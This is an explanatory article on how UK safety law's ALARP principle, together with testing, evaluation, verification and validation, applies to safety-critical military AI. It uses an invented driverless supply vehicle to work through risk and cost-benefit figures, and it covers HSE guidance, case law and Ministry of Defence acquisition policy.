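# Assuring safety-critical military AI: testing, evaluation, verification and validation under the ALARP principle

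## What is being assured, and what do the basic terms mean?

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that equipment does not expose people to more danger than its owner may accept. Armed forces have long done this for engines, munitions and flight software. It is harder for learned components, which are parts of a system, typically neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. In Britain the test is ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), which requires whoever controls a tolerable risk to life to keep reducing it until further reduction would demand a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for defence contractors, applies that test to every identified risk to life from military systems, unless a law, regulation or policy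 sets a stricter one.

### Safety-critical functions

A function is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure someone, whatever technology performs it. Triggering a lorry's brakes is safety-critical but sorting archive photographs is not, even if very similar neural networks perform both functions.

Uncrewed vehicles and aircraft are the clearest case of safety-critical military AI, because an error can directly affect how they move. According to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British Army has spent eight weeks experimenting with a swarm of eight uncrewed aircraft, and the same technology could also suit ground vehicles. With no operator in continuous control, the user carries less of the responsibility for safety. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes this responsibility as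 shifting to the designer, the developer and the tester.

A target-recognition aid marks objects in imagery, and a person acts on the marks. *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* describes a trial in which soldiers at a base in Essex used such tools to find dozens of replica mines and other munitions in data from small drones. On a real minefield, a missed mine endangers the next engineer to walk that ground. A false alarm mostly wastes time, though after enough of them the engineer will start to ignore the tool.

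Planning and decision-support tools are even further from the physical harm, but a route planner can send a convoy over a bridge that cannot carry its weight, and a medical tool can prioritise casualties in the wrong order. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes trials in October 2025 in which participants reviewed triage decisions in simulated mass-casualty scenes and said whether they would delegate to the "medic" who made them, learning only afterwards that it was an AI. The danger with these tools is a wrong answer that looks right, and the Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), warns of this in systems whose output is not physical. The directive covers decision-support tools as well as robots, but the American guidebook leaves out human decision aids that do not physically act, so a tester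 who relied on it alone would have no guidance for the triage tool.

Existing test methods may also be poorly suited to the newest planning tools. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) collected 240 test practices from the literature and identified eight assumptions behind them about the system being tested. It then described how "agentic" systems, which pursue a goal through a chain of their own actions, can violate those assumptions.

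### The supply vehicle

A simpler machine is enough to explain the terms. Picture an army that runs driverless supply vehicles between a depot and its forward positions. A camera feeds a learned person detector, and the vehicle brakes when the detector reports someone in its path. The example and all its figures are invented:

- The fleet meets a person in its path 10,000 times a year.
- The detector misses 1 person in 10,000.
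- A miss kills 1 time in 10.
- 200 soldiers share the exposure.
- The service life is 10 years.

On these invented figures, the fleet misses one person a year on average, and the expected number of deaths over its life is 10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 10 = 1. If the misses are independent, there is about a 37% chance that the fleet kills no one over its life and about a 26% chance that it kills two or more people. Ten years without a death would therefore be weak evidence that the detector is better than assumed here.

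### How a learned component gets its behaviour

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The person detector takes an image and outputs a set of boxes, each with a score for how strongly the calculation indicates that the box contains a person. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the boxes are useless.

Training begins with people, who draw a correct box round every person in a large collection of images. Software passes an image through the network, compares the network's boxes with the human ones and computes a loss, a single number that grows as the match gets worse. For each weight *w* it then works out how the loss *L* would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

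*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the step size. The software repeats this step many times over the whole collection, until the engineers judge the performance good enough and freeze the weights. The frozen calculation then goes into the vehicle.

Data does the job here that a specification does in ordinary programming, and collections can be very large. The Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* describes a Ukrainian database with sensor information from over 6 million detections of tanks, artillery, infantry and other objects. The ministry's AI directive requires developers to keep three sets of data apart. Training data adjusts the weights, test data shows the developers when to stop, and verification data goes to a separate team that checks the result. (The vocabulary is a trap for anyone who comes from machine learning,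 where the data that tells developers when to stop is usually the "validation set" and the final independent check is the "test set".)

Nobody writes the detailed rules for a learned component because nobody knows how. A programmer can write "brake if a person is in the path" in one line, but can't write down which arrangements of pixels count as a person in every posture, uniform and light. The Ministry of Defence identifies such large and complex ranges of input as the area where conventional software fails and AI is useful. The drawback is that engineers can often trace a requirement only part of the way into a learned component, whereas in conventional safety software they can trace each requirement down to the code that implements it, and back up again. For example, the requirement to detect people exists, and so do the weights, but no particular group of weights implements "kneeling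 person".

This is also why a detector can fail on an image that resembles one it handles correctly. Training lowers the loss on the examples but does not specify which image features the detector should rely on. Suppose most soldiers in the training images wore dark clothing on pale tracks. The score might then depend heavily on contrast with the ground, and a soldier in a sand-coloured smock, at the same distance on the same track, might score too low to trigger the brakes. The two scenes are practically the same to a human driver. AI can rely on different features of the data than a human does, as the Ministry of Defence notes when it tells developers to take care with synthetic images.

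The score can change substantially even when the scene has barely changed. For a slight change to an image, the change in the score is roughly the sum, over all the pixels, of each pixel's change multiplied by the score's sensitivity to that pixel. Most faint changes largely cancel out in this sum. But an image may have millions of pixels, so if their changes happen to push the score in the same direction, they can add up to a large shift while remaining invisible. Such failures may be rare, and a tester cannot find them by looking for images that seem difficult.

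### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

Nobody can read the detector's rules from its weights, so much of the evidence has to come from observing what it does. The Ministry of Defence likewise reasons that it may be impossible to explain a single decision in human terms, but people can still measure the system's performance and overall level of risk. This work is collectively called testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEV&V). The four terms name different activities, although writers often treat them as one.

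Testing means running the detector under known conditions and recording the output. For the supply vehicle, a team might send volunteers and dummies across a track, upright and crouching, by day and at dusk, with the vehicle at a safe distance. The team would log every case in which the detector finds no one.

Evaluation means judging the system's performance from the log. Two detectors with the same number of misses can deserve opposite verdicts. The vehicle still stops in time if its detector briefly misses people far down the track, but not if it misses people who step out from behind a wall.

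Verification compares the detector with its written requirements, and validation compares it with what its users need. The ministry's shorthand is "did we build it right" and "did we build the right thing". Suppose the requirement is that the detector miss no more than 1 standing person in 10,000. A large enough trial with standing people could verify that. But soldiers near a front line also kneel, lie down and carry one another, so a detector that passes verification can still fail validation because the requirement covers only standing people, even if all the testing was done correctly.

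Testing is a method, and verification and validation are purposes it can serve, as *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out for civil cars. A single track test may contribute to both. Usage also varies between authors. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a critique of weakened risk thresholds for AI, ties verification specifically to safety specifications and requires validation to show that there is no unacceptable risk in the real operating environment. On that definition, showing that the supply vehicle delivers supplies on time would not be enough to validate it.

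Testers also have to decide how much to include in the "system" under test. A target-recognition aid has an operator, who affects the result. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that an algorithm with 95% reliability may do worse in service than one with 90% if people struggle to correct the first one's errors. As a hypothetical example, if operators corrected 20% of the first algorithm's errors and 70% of the second's, 4% of the first's outputs would remain wrong, compared with 3% of the second's. Testing the algorithms alone would therefore favour the one that performs worse in use.

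### Operating conditions, residual risk and the safety case

A test result means little unless the test conditions are stated. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work. For the supply vehicle, it might be marked tracks behind the forward positions, in daylight, below a set speed, without fog or blowing dust. The invented miss rate of 1 in 10,000 is an average over encounters in those conditions. It does not apply to night driving, and even within the ODD the misses may be concentrated in particular conditions, such as low sun. The Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour within the ODD. When a team buys a civil product, it must also identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the maker designed for and those the army will meet, which include an enemy who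 wants the product to fail.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the chosen safety measures are working. If the detector and the brakes are the only measures on the supply vehicle, the residual risk is the one expected death in ten years. A lower speed limit would reduce it. A residual figure that assumes the measures are working leaves out the days when one is broken or a tired crew has switched it off.

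Assurance means gathering evidence and arguing from it, so that a decision maker knows how much confidence a system deserves. In British defence the decision maker is often a duty holder, the named person who answers for the risk to life from an activity. Assurance is easily confused with risk reduction, but it does not itself make a system safer. Another thousand test runs would not make a vehicle less dangerous, as driving it more slowly would, but the duty holder would learn more about the risk and might act on it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) bases the process on explicit claims, each with its own evidence, from the origin of the training data to reports of cybersecurity tests, and continues it after the system enters service.

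This work usually produces a safety case. ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's guidance for its project teams, takes its definition from the contractors' standard, which describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The case must therefore explain what the test results prove and why they are enough. The reference to a given application and environment limits the claim to the ODD, so a safety case for the supply vehicle on daylight tracks does not cover the same vehicle in a town at night.

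### Safety, effectiveness and lawfulness

"Safe" has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. In the contractors' standard, it means freedom from death, injury and damage to health for people including Ministry of Defence employees and the general public. Harm that the user intends to inflict on an enemy is a separate matter, and the ministry distinguishes harmful effects from intended military effects in its AI directive.

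A system can be safe without being effective. A supply vehicle that halts at every shadow might have an excellent safety case because it will hardly ever run anybody over, but it will hardly ever deliver anything. The Ministry of Defence does, however, apply its safety standard to effectiveness, survivability and reliability where risk to life results. The standard seems to cover a vehicle that stalls under fire with soldiers sheltering behind it. It is much less clear whether it also covers a platoon that runs short of ammunition two days later as a result.

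Lawfulness has its own rules and reviews. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement on military AI, treats safe use and legal use separately. In armed conflict, any use of AI must satisfy four principles of international humanitarian law: distinction between fighters and civilians, necessity, humanity and proportionality. New weapons also go through a legal review under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. These requirements matter a great deal for a recognition aid but have little bearing on the supply vehicle, which has no target. An aid that identifies artillery accurately may serve its operators well and pose no danger to them, but a commander who uses it to strike a gun beside a crowded hospital may still break the law.

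ALARP applies only to safety, but safety and legal questions can overlap. If the aid labels a bus as an armoured vehicle and a commander fires on it, the passengers are bystanders harmed by a malfunction, and the strike also raises the legal issue of distinction. An ALARP argument could show that the ministry had done everything reasonably practicable to make such errors rare, but not that the commander was entitled to fire.

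## What does ALARP require, and how far does it bind a defence ministry?

ALARP comes from ordinary workplace law, and the case that defined it concerned a coal mine. Applying it to an army raises the questions of what the test requires of anyone who controls a risk and whether anyone can hold a defence ministry to it.

### From a mine to a general duty

On 6 November 1947 a collapsing wall crushed a miner at Marine Colliery in Wales, according to a practitioners' forum discussion, *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*. The law required the owner to secure the roof and sides of the mine's roads, unless the owner could show that this was not reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant.

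Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may omit a safety measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must do this before any accident, based on what is known or knowable at the time. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

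The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 turned this into a general duty. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 extends the duty to other people whom the work may affect. The statute uses that phrase, often shortened to SFAIRP, whereas risk specialists use ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, applies the same tests to both. In its principles for inspectors, HSE warns only that legal proceedings must use the term in the relevant legislation.

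Unusually for criminal law, the accused carries part of the burden of proof. The prosecution must prove that the employer exposed people to a risk, but under section 40 of the Act the accused must then prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), Lord Jauncey confirmed that the defendant carries this onus, and that the court must weigh the likelihood of the harm against the means, including cost, of eliminating it. In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), the Court of Appeal rejected the defendant's argument that the reversed burden breached the presumption of innocence. According to Albion Chambers' *Regulatory Newsletter December 2010* (2010), written by barristers, a defendant can still contest whether there was a risk at all, whether it was reasonably foreseeable, and whether reducing it further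 would have been proportionate.

An employer who uses a learned component therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the prosecution can't explain the component's failures. If nobody can say what a second sensor would have achieved or cost, that gap counts against the employer.

The word "grossly" is subject to some dispute. SHP Online's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a prosecution, and that it predates the 1974 Act. The forum discussion adds that the House of Lords dropped the word in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), another mining case. HSE still uses gross disproportion, but concedes that the courts have given little guidance and no authoritative ruling on how much disproportion counts as gross. The numbers that engineers attach to the word are regulatory practice and would not bind a court.

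### Which risks are tolerable

ALARP applies to tolerable risks, so there has to be some way of deciding which risks are tolerable. Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the Sizewell B nuclear power station inquiry recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the subject. HSE published its framework in 1988, and later set it out for workplace hazards generally in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It has three regions, with boundaries expressed as one person's risk of death in a year:

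| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefit, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Keep reducing it until the next step would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, but the legal duty remains |

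The limit for the public is stricter because other people impose the risk on them in the wider interest of society. HSE calls all these figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), and about 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying.

The fleet of supply vehicles in the previous section's invented example is expected to kill 0.1 people a year. Since 200 soldiers share that risk, each soldier's yearly risk of death is 0.1 / 200, or 1 in 2,000. That is half the limit for workers, so the risk is tolerable if it is ALARP. But it is more than six times the farming figure, even though it comes from a single type of machine.

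The average may understate the risk to the most exposed soldiers. HSE assesses risk for a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard. Suppose that 20 of the 200 soldiers work at the depot gate and account for half of all encounters. Each of them then faces a yearly risk of 0.05 / 20, or 1 in 400, which is in the unacceptable region even though the group average is not.

The army could also lower each soldier's risk without saving anyone. If it rotated 400 soldiers through the same duties, each would face a risk of 1 in 4,000 a year, but the fleet would still be expected to kill one person in ten years. The limits protect individuals from carrying too much of the danger. The total number of deaths matters in the next part of the test, when the army compares a safety measure's cost with its benefit.

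HSE also treats an accident that kills many people at once as worse than the same number of separate deaths. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. This criterion matters little for a vehicle that strikes one pedestrian, but an army that used the same vehicle to carry munitions past a barracks would need to consider it. However, HSE derived the figure from chemical installations and doubts that it suits very different hazards.

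HSE (2025) announced a review of its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001, and moved the old versions to the National Archives. It said it did not intend to change the principles in the tolerability framework. In a later account of how it regulates, HSE says that it still relies on the framework but that the framework is not guidance for those who carry the duty. A defence contractor who cites the framework's figure of 1 in 1,000 is therefore using a tool meant for the regulator's own decisions.

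### Good practice comes first

Most ALARP decisions need no calculation. HSE inspectors usually compare an employer's measures with relevant good practice, meaning the established precautions that HSE accepts as reducing a particular risk to ALARP. The people who established the practice already weighed the costs, feasibility and remaining risk, so each employer need not do so again. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the same *Edwards* definition that inspectors use, but an employer following good practice will seldom have to work through it.

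HSE says in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that such an analysis cannot be the sole argument for an ALARP decision or undermine existing good practice. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* allows an exception to good practice only where the employer can demonstrate unequivocally that an alternative is at least as effective. It also rules out using the analysis to justify an intolerable risk or clearly poor engineering.

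This order makes sense because the party that would have to pay for a safety measure usually estimates its cost and benefit, and a small change in an uncertain estimate can reverse the result. That party would find it harder to justify leaving out a precaution that everyone else already takes.

For the supply vehicle, good practice would start with measures that don't involve AI, such as separating walkways from vehicle routes in the depot, limiting speed and maintaining the brakes. The army couldn't justify omitting the walkways by calculating that the detector makes them poor value for money.

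The detector itself is a harder case. Existing health and safety law covers it, and HSE (2026) recorded in its January board minutes that employers must identify and manage workplace risks from AI like any others. But HSE is still working with standards bodies on benchmarks for how AI interacts with machinery. Common practice among makers of driverless vehicles would not be enough to show that the risk is ALARP, since HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short of that standard. Where no good practice clearly fits, the employer has to evaluate the risk explicitly.

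### The cost-benefit rule

An employer must take a proposed measure unless

cost / (deaths averted × value of preventing a death) > disproportion factor

The left-hand side is the ratio of cost to benefit. The disproportion factor is the highest that ratio can be before the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. A factor of 1 would make this an ordinary cost-benefit test, and any higher factor favours safety.

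The cost includes buying, installing, operating and maintaining the measure, training people to use it and any lasting loss of output. The employer must subtract savings and leave out unnecessary extras. Whether the employer can afford the measure is irrelevant, because HSE applies the same standard to rich and poor organisations. A defence ministry following this guidance could not use an exhausted equipment budget as a reason to refuse a sensor.

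HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives the value of preventing a death as £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About £1.69 million of this is for the lost life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost production. The older checklist still shows a 2003 figure of £1,336,800, which would make almost any measure look worse value than it is today.

HSE has no formula for the disproportion factor. Its nuclear inspectors started from a submission to the Sizewell B inquiry that proposed a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. In the checklist, HSE says only that the factor is above 1 and rises with the risk, and that a factor above 10 is unlikely in the worked example.

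In that example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, but its probability is only 1 in 100,000 a year. Over 25 years the expected benefit of eliminating it is £9,283. Even at a factor of 10, the company would need to spend only about £93,000. Even a large catastrophe can justify only a small outlay if it is rare enough, so the estimate of its frequency is very important.

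### Would the army have to buy a second sensor?

Now suppose that the army could fit a second sensor to its supply vehicles, for example a thermal camera. In this invented case it would cost £3 million over the fleet's life and remove 90% of the detector's misses. The expected number of deaths over ten years would fall from 1 to 0.1, so the sensor would avert 0.9 deaths. At an illustrative £2 million per death, the benefit is

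0.9 × £2 million = £1.8 million

and the ratio of cost to benefit is

£3 million / £1.8 million ≈ 1.7

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the sensor, but ALARP with a factor of 3 requires the army to fit it at any price up to £5.4 million.

Reasonable changes to the method don't alter the answer:

- HSE's own value of £2,264,000 raises the benefit to about £2.04 million and lowers the ratio to 1.5.
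- HSE allows employers to discount future safety benefits, at no more than 1.5% a year. If the army pays the £3 million at the start, the benefit falls to about £1.7 million and the ratio rises to 1.8.
- The simple rule counts only deaths, but HSE also counts injuries. The sensor prevents nine misses, about eight of which would not have been fatal. If each of those eight caused an injury with at least a week off work, which HSE values at £45,600, the benefit would rise by about £370,000 and the ratio would fall to 1.4.

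The factor matters more than any of these adjustments. Someone who argued for a factor of 1.5 could refuse the sensor on the original figures, and no court has said that 3 is correct. But the army would have to defend a lower factor for soldiers whose risk is already half the limit, against HSE's principle that the factor should rise with the risk. The calculation also assumes that the miss rate is known, and a later section covers cases where it isn't.

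After fitting the sensor, the army would still have to consider the next measure. Each soldier's risk would have fallen to 1 in 20,000 a year, which is still 50 times the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. However, the army would have much less left to gain. Eliminating the remaining 0.1 expected deaths would be worth £200,000, so with a factor of 3 the army would not have to spend more than £600,000 on doing so.

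The choice is less straightforward if the army could instead buy a £500,000 sensor that removes 60% of misses. This sensor would avert 0.6 deaths, worth £1.2 million, so it is plainly worth buying. HSE tells inspectors to compare each option with the present situation and to expect the one with the lowest remaining risk, provided its cost is not grossly disproportionate. On that approach, the £3 million sensor still has a cost-to-benefit ratio of 1.7, so the army must choose it.

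Compared with the cheap sensor, however, the expensive one costs an extra £2.5 million and averts an extra 0.3 deaths, worth £600,000, which gives a ratio of about 4.2. With a factor of 3, the army could refuse the upgrade. HSE recommends a similar comparison for an installation that is still being built, where the cost of safety is hard to separate from other costs. The comparison then starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable. If the cheap sensor were established practice, a new vehicle could end up with less protection than an old one awaiting a refit, even though HSE generally expects new plant to achieve lower risks than old plant. A safety case that gives a ratio should therefore also state what the measure was compared with.

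Safety measures can also create new risks. A second sensor might make the vehicle stop more often, leaving its escorts exposed to enemy fire. HSE treats a risk from a different hazard separately, and the employer must reduce that risk to ALARP too. If the new risk, once properly controlled, is still greater than the one the measure was meant to prevent, the employer should not introduce the measure. An army could therefore have to reject the second sensor if the extra stops under fire added more risk than the sensor was meant to prevent.

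### The Crown's partial exemption

The Ministry of Defence is part of the Crown, which in British law means the state acting through ministers and their departments. Section 48 of the 1974 Act binds the Crown to the general duties, including those to employees and the public, and treats people in the service of the Crown as its employees. But it exempts the Crown from the Act's provisions on enforcement notices and criminal offences. HSE therefore cannot prosecute the ministry under the Act, and the reversed burden of proof in section 40 never applies to it.

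HSE can issue a Crown censure, which carries no fine but formally records that the evidence would have given a realistic prospect of conviction if the body had not been immune. HSE censured the ministry in 2016 over the deaths of three reservists on a march in the Brecon Beacons.

The exemption does not cover individuals or contractors. Section 48 leaves Crown servants open to prosecution for their own offences, and a company that supplies the ministry can be prosecuted like any other. Martin-Baker, which makes ejection seats, pleaded guilty to a breach of the Act after a seat killed a Red Arrows pilot on the ground, and was fined £1.1 million in 2018. The maker of a defective person detector could face a similar prosecution, even though the ministry that bought it could not.

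The Secretary of State may also by order exempt the Crown from the general duties themselves where the safety of the state requires it. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 does allow the ministry to be prosecuted over some deaths caused by gross management failures. Section 4 excludes operations in which the armed forces face attack, work that directly supports those operations, and hazardous training for them. The exclusion would very probably cover driving supplies to forward positions under threat.

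### What the ministry has imposed on itself

Ministry policy goes further than the enforceable law. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2024), part of its department-wide safety policy, applies ALARP to all defence activities on the authority of the Secretary of State. Whoever controls an activity must be able to show that the cost of further mitigation is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. For military activities that need enhanced safety management, a duty holder must make sure that every risk to life is both ALARP and tolerable. HSE uses "dutyholder" more broadly, for any person or organisation that creates a risk.

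The two conditions are separate. The ministry acknowledges that a risk can be ALARP and still high, for example if no affordable measure could make a route through a minefield much safer. The duty holder must then decide whether anyone should take that risk.

The ministry's version of the three regions differs from HSE's in two ways. Its boundaries move with the operating circumstances, and it allows risks in the unacceptable region in exceptional cases, such as actual or imminent combat or the saving of a life. HSE acknowledges that what is tolerable "may differ in peace or war", but the ministry has turned that remark into a working exception. As worded, the exception relaxes the limit on risk but not the duty to reduce it. A commander may send the supply vehicle through a crowded position under fire, but should still slow it down if doing so requires little sacrifice.

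Second, in the ministry's diagram, a risk towards the bottom of the tolerable region is tolerable if the cost of reducing it "would exceed the benefit gained", which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. HSE tells its inspectors that the disproportion must always be gross, even for smaller risks. A project team could therefore use the diagram to reject a measure that an HSE inspector would expect it to adopt.

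### Overseas and in combat

The 1974 Act applies in Great Britain and to certain offshore activities, but it does not generally apply to the army abroad. Ministry of Defence policy does, because *JSP 815 Volume 1 Defence Safety Management System (Framework)* (2023) covers military and civilian staff and contractors in any location. Organisations overseas must consider defence policy, guidance on applying British standards and the host nation's safety expectations, particularly where these conflict. This is less definite than the position at home, since a duty to consider several standards does not establish which one prevails.

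Soldiers and their families can also sue. Until 1987 the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 largely prevented service personnel from claiming damages for injuries caused by the negligence of their colleagues or the ministry. Parliament lifted that bar, although ministers can revive it for warlike operations. Under the doctrine of combat immunity, the courts still will not hold the government or its soldiers liable in negligence for what they do in the course of fighting. In *Mulcahy v Ministry of Defence* (1996) the doctrine defeated the claim of a soldier who said his sergeant had negligently fired a howitzer during the Gulf War and damaged his hearing.

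*Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) narrowed the doctrine's use in claims about equipment. Some of the claims arose after one British Challenger tank fired on another in Iraq in 2003. These claimants said the ministry should have provided better target-identification equipment and training. Other claims concerned soldiers killed by roadside bombs in lightly armoured Snatch Land Rovers. The ministry asked the Supreme Court to strike the claims out before trial.

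The court refused by four votes to three. Lord Hope, for the majority, held that combat immunity should be interpreted narrowly and does not automatically cover decisions about equipment and training made far from the fighting. All seven justices agreed that the soldiers in Iraq had been within the United Kingdom's jurisdiction under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. The majority still warned against imposing unrealistic or excessively burdensome duties on the armed forces. It thought that right-to-life claims would probably fail if they challenged high-level political choices about procurement, or the actions of people in direct contact with the enemy.

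The court decided that the claims could go to trial; it did not find the ministry negligent. It also did not apply ALARP. A claimant in negligence has to prove that the ministry failed to take reasonable care, whereas an employer prosecuted under the 1974 Act has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The distinction the court drew still matters for military AI. If a project team in England decides against the second sensor and a supply vehicle later kills a soldier abroad, combat immunity may well not protect that decision. It is much more likely to protect an officer who sends the vehicle forward at night because a position under attack is running out of ammunition.

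### Foreign civilians

Within Great Britain, section 3 of the 1974 Act protects anyone the work may affect, whatever their nationality. Civilians near a British operation abroad have no equivalent statutory protection. The ministry's policy covers its activities abroad, and the standard for its contractors includes the general public among the people a system must not harm, but these civilians cannot directly enforce either the policy or the standard.

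If the 200 people exposed to the supply vehicle were villagers rather than soldiers, the risk of 1 in 2,000 would be five times HSE's limit for the public. A project team that counted everyone on the route as a worker would wrongly classify that risk as tolerable.

Foreign civilians have sometimes succeeded in court. In *Bici v Ministry of Defence* (2004), the High Court held the ministry liable after British peacekeepers fired on a car carrying Kosovar civilians in Pristina, and rejected the argument that combat immunity covered the shooting. In *Al-Skeini v United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that the Convention protected Iraqi civilians killed during British security operations in Basra, where Britain was exercising powers normally held by a government. In *Georgia v Russia (II)* (2021), however, the same court found that a state generally lacks the jurisdiction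 needed for the Convention to apply during the active phase of hostilities. A civilian struck by a driverless vehicle during an occupation would therefore have a better chance under the Convention than one struck during an advance.

### Australia's version of the duty

Australia puts more of the test into the statute. Section 17 of its Work Health and Safety Act 2011 requires duty holders to eliminate risks "so far as is reasonably practicable" and, where they cannot, to minimise them. Section 18 lists what they must weigh: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what they know or ought to know about the hazard and the ways of controlling it, and whether those ways are available and suitable. Only after assessing the risk and the available controls do they consider cost, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Because the Act itself uses the word "grossly", Australia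 avoids the British argument over whether it belongs in the test.

The Australian Act also covers more of defence. It counts members of the Defence Force as workers, binds the Commonwealth and, unlike its British counterpart, makes the Commonwealth liable for offences. The Commonwealth could in principle be prosecuted for deciding to reject the second sensor.

Under section 12D, nothing in the Act requires or permits anyone to act in a way that would, or could reasonably be expected to, prejudice Australia's defence. The section also allows the Chief of the Defence Force to declare in writing that specified provisions do not apply to particular activities or members. The full duty would normally apply to an Australian supply vehicle on a training range, but it might not apply on operations, depending on what the Chief had declared and whether a given precaution would hinder the mission.

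## How does the UK Ministry of Defence apply ALARP when it buys AI?

The UK Ministry of Defence puts AI-enabled systems through the same safety process as lorries or radars, with extra duties for the machine-learned parts. It has no separate ALARP test for AI. The *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2024), known as JSP 376, sets out the process. Its one paragraph on autonomous systems and AI tells programme leaders to consider how they will assure safety and refers them to the ministry's AI directive, JSP 936.

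The directive does not mention ALARP by name. The Ministry of Defence wrote it as an addition to existing policy, so it refers teams to the general safety policies that contain the ALARP duty, and to two defence standards. The 2023 edition of Defence Standard 00-056, the contractors' standard, covers the safety of whole systems. The 2021 edition of Defence Standard 00-055 covers software and other programmable parts, but the ministry cautions that machine learning is the only kind of AI it deals with. A route planner that follows only hand-written rules may therefore need safety requirements that 00-055 does not supply.

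The directive sets no maximum error rate. Confidence in a system must match how much people rely on it, and whoever owns the risk judges whether the evidence is adequate. The hypothetical supply vehicle's miss rate of 1 in 10,000 is therefore not enough by itself to pass or fail the vehicle. The ministry also declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, arguing that compliance depends on how a system does its job.

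### Who answers for the risk

Two people share responsibility for safety. The senior responsible owner (SRO) leads the programme and, under the Ministry of Defence's acquisition policy, is accountable for delivering equipment that is "safe to operate". The "User" is accountable for keeping it safe to operate in service and for making sure that people operate it safely. The User is usually someone in one of the military commands, rather than the soldier who handles the equipment. Where an activity needs enhanced safety management, the User may also be a duty holder.

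The safety case passes from one to the other. At each main stage, someone signs a safety case report, which summarises the current argument.

| Stage | What the team does | Who signs or accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Sets safety requirements and compares possible concepts | The SRO signs |
| Assessment | Compares designs and recommends one | The SRO signs and the User endorses |
| Demonstration | Runs trials, which supply most of the detailed evidence | The SRO should sign before manufacture |
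| Manufacture and entry into service | Completes the safety argument | The User signs and accepts the residual risk |
| Service | Keeps the safety case up to date | The User signs again at appropriate points |

The SRO may pay a contractor to write the safety case but remains accountable for it. A supplier's own safety case is not enough, because it holds only if the army meets the supplier's assumptions. For example, the maker of the supply vehicle might assume that everyone on the route wears a reflective vest. Soldiers near an enemy will not wear one, so the vehicle could be unsafe for the army even if the maker's argument is sound.

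Nobody outside this chain declares the risk ALARP. The Acquisition Safety Cell, a head-office team, advises the committee that approves the spending. The ministry says that the cell gives no opinion on the safety of what a programme produces, which is hard to reconcile with the same policy having it advise on "confidence that the programme will deliver a safe capability". The Defence Safety Authority, which is independent of the activities it regulates, sets rules for each domain and checks programmes against them. But the first person to declare the risk ALARP wants the programme to succeed, and the User, who declares it next, wants the equipment. The User also has a strong reason to be careful, because they must answer for what happens afterwards.

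### Turning safety into a requirement

A high-risk or complex programme must include safety among the candidates for its key requirements. The Ministry of Defence advises SROs not to use "ALARP and Tolerable" as the measure of success, because the User makes that judgement later from the whole safety case. The requirement needs to be one that a tester can measure. For the supply vehicle, the requirement might be that the detector finds the person in at least 9,999 of every 10,000 encounters.

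Meeting that number would satisfy the requirement but would not show that the risk is ALARP. The army would still have to ask whether adding a second sensor was reasonably practicable. In the previous section's invented case, it was reasonably practicable at any price up to £5.4 million, with a disproportion factor of 3. A contract that rewards only the miss rate gives the supplier no reason to suggest the sensor.

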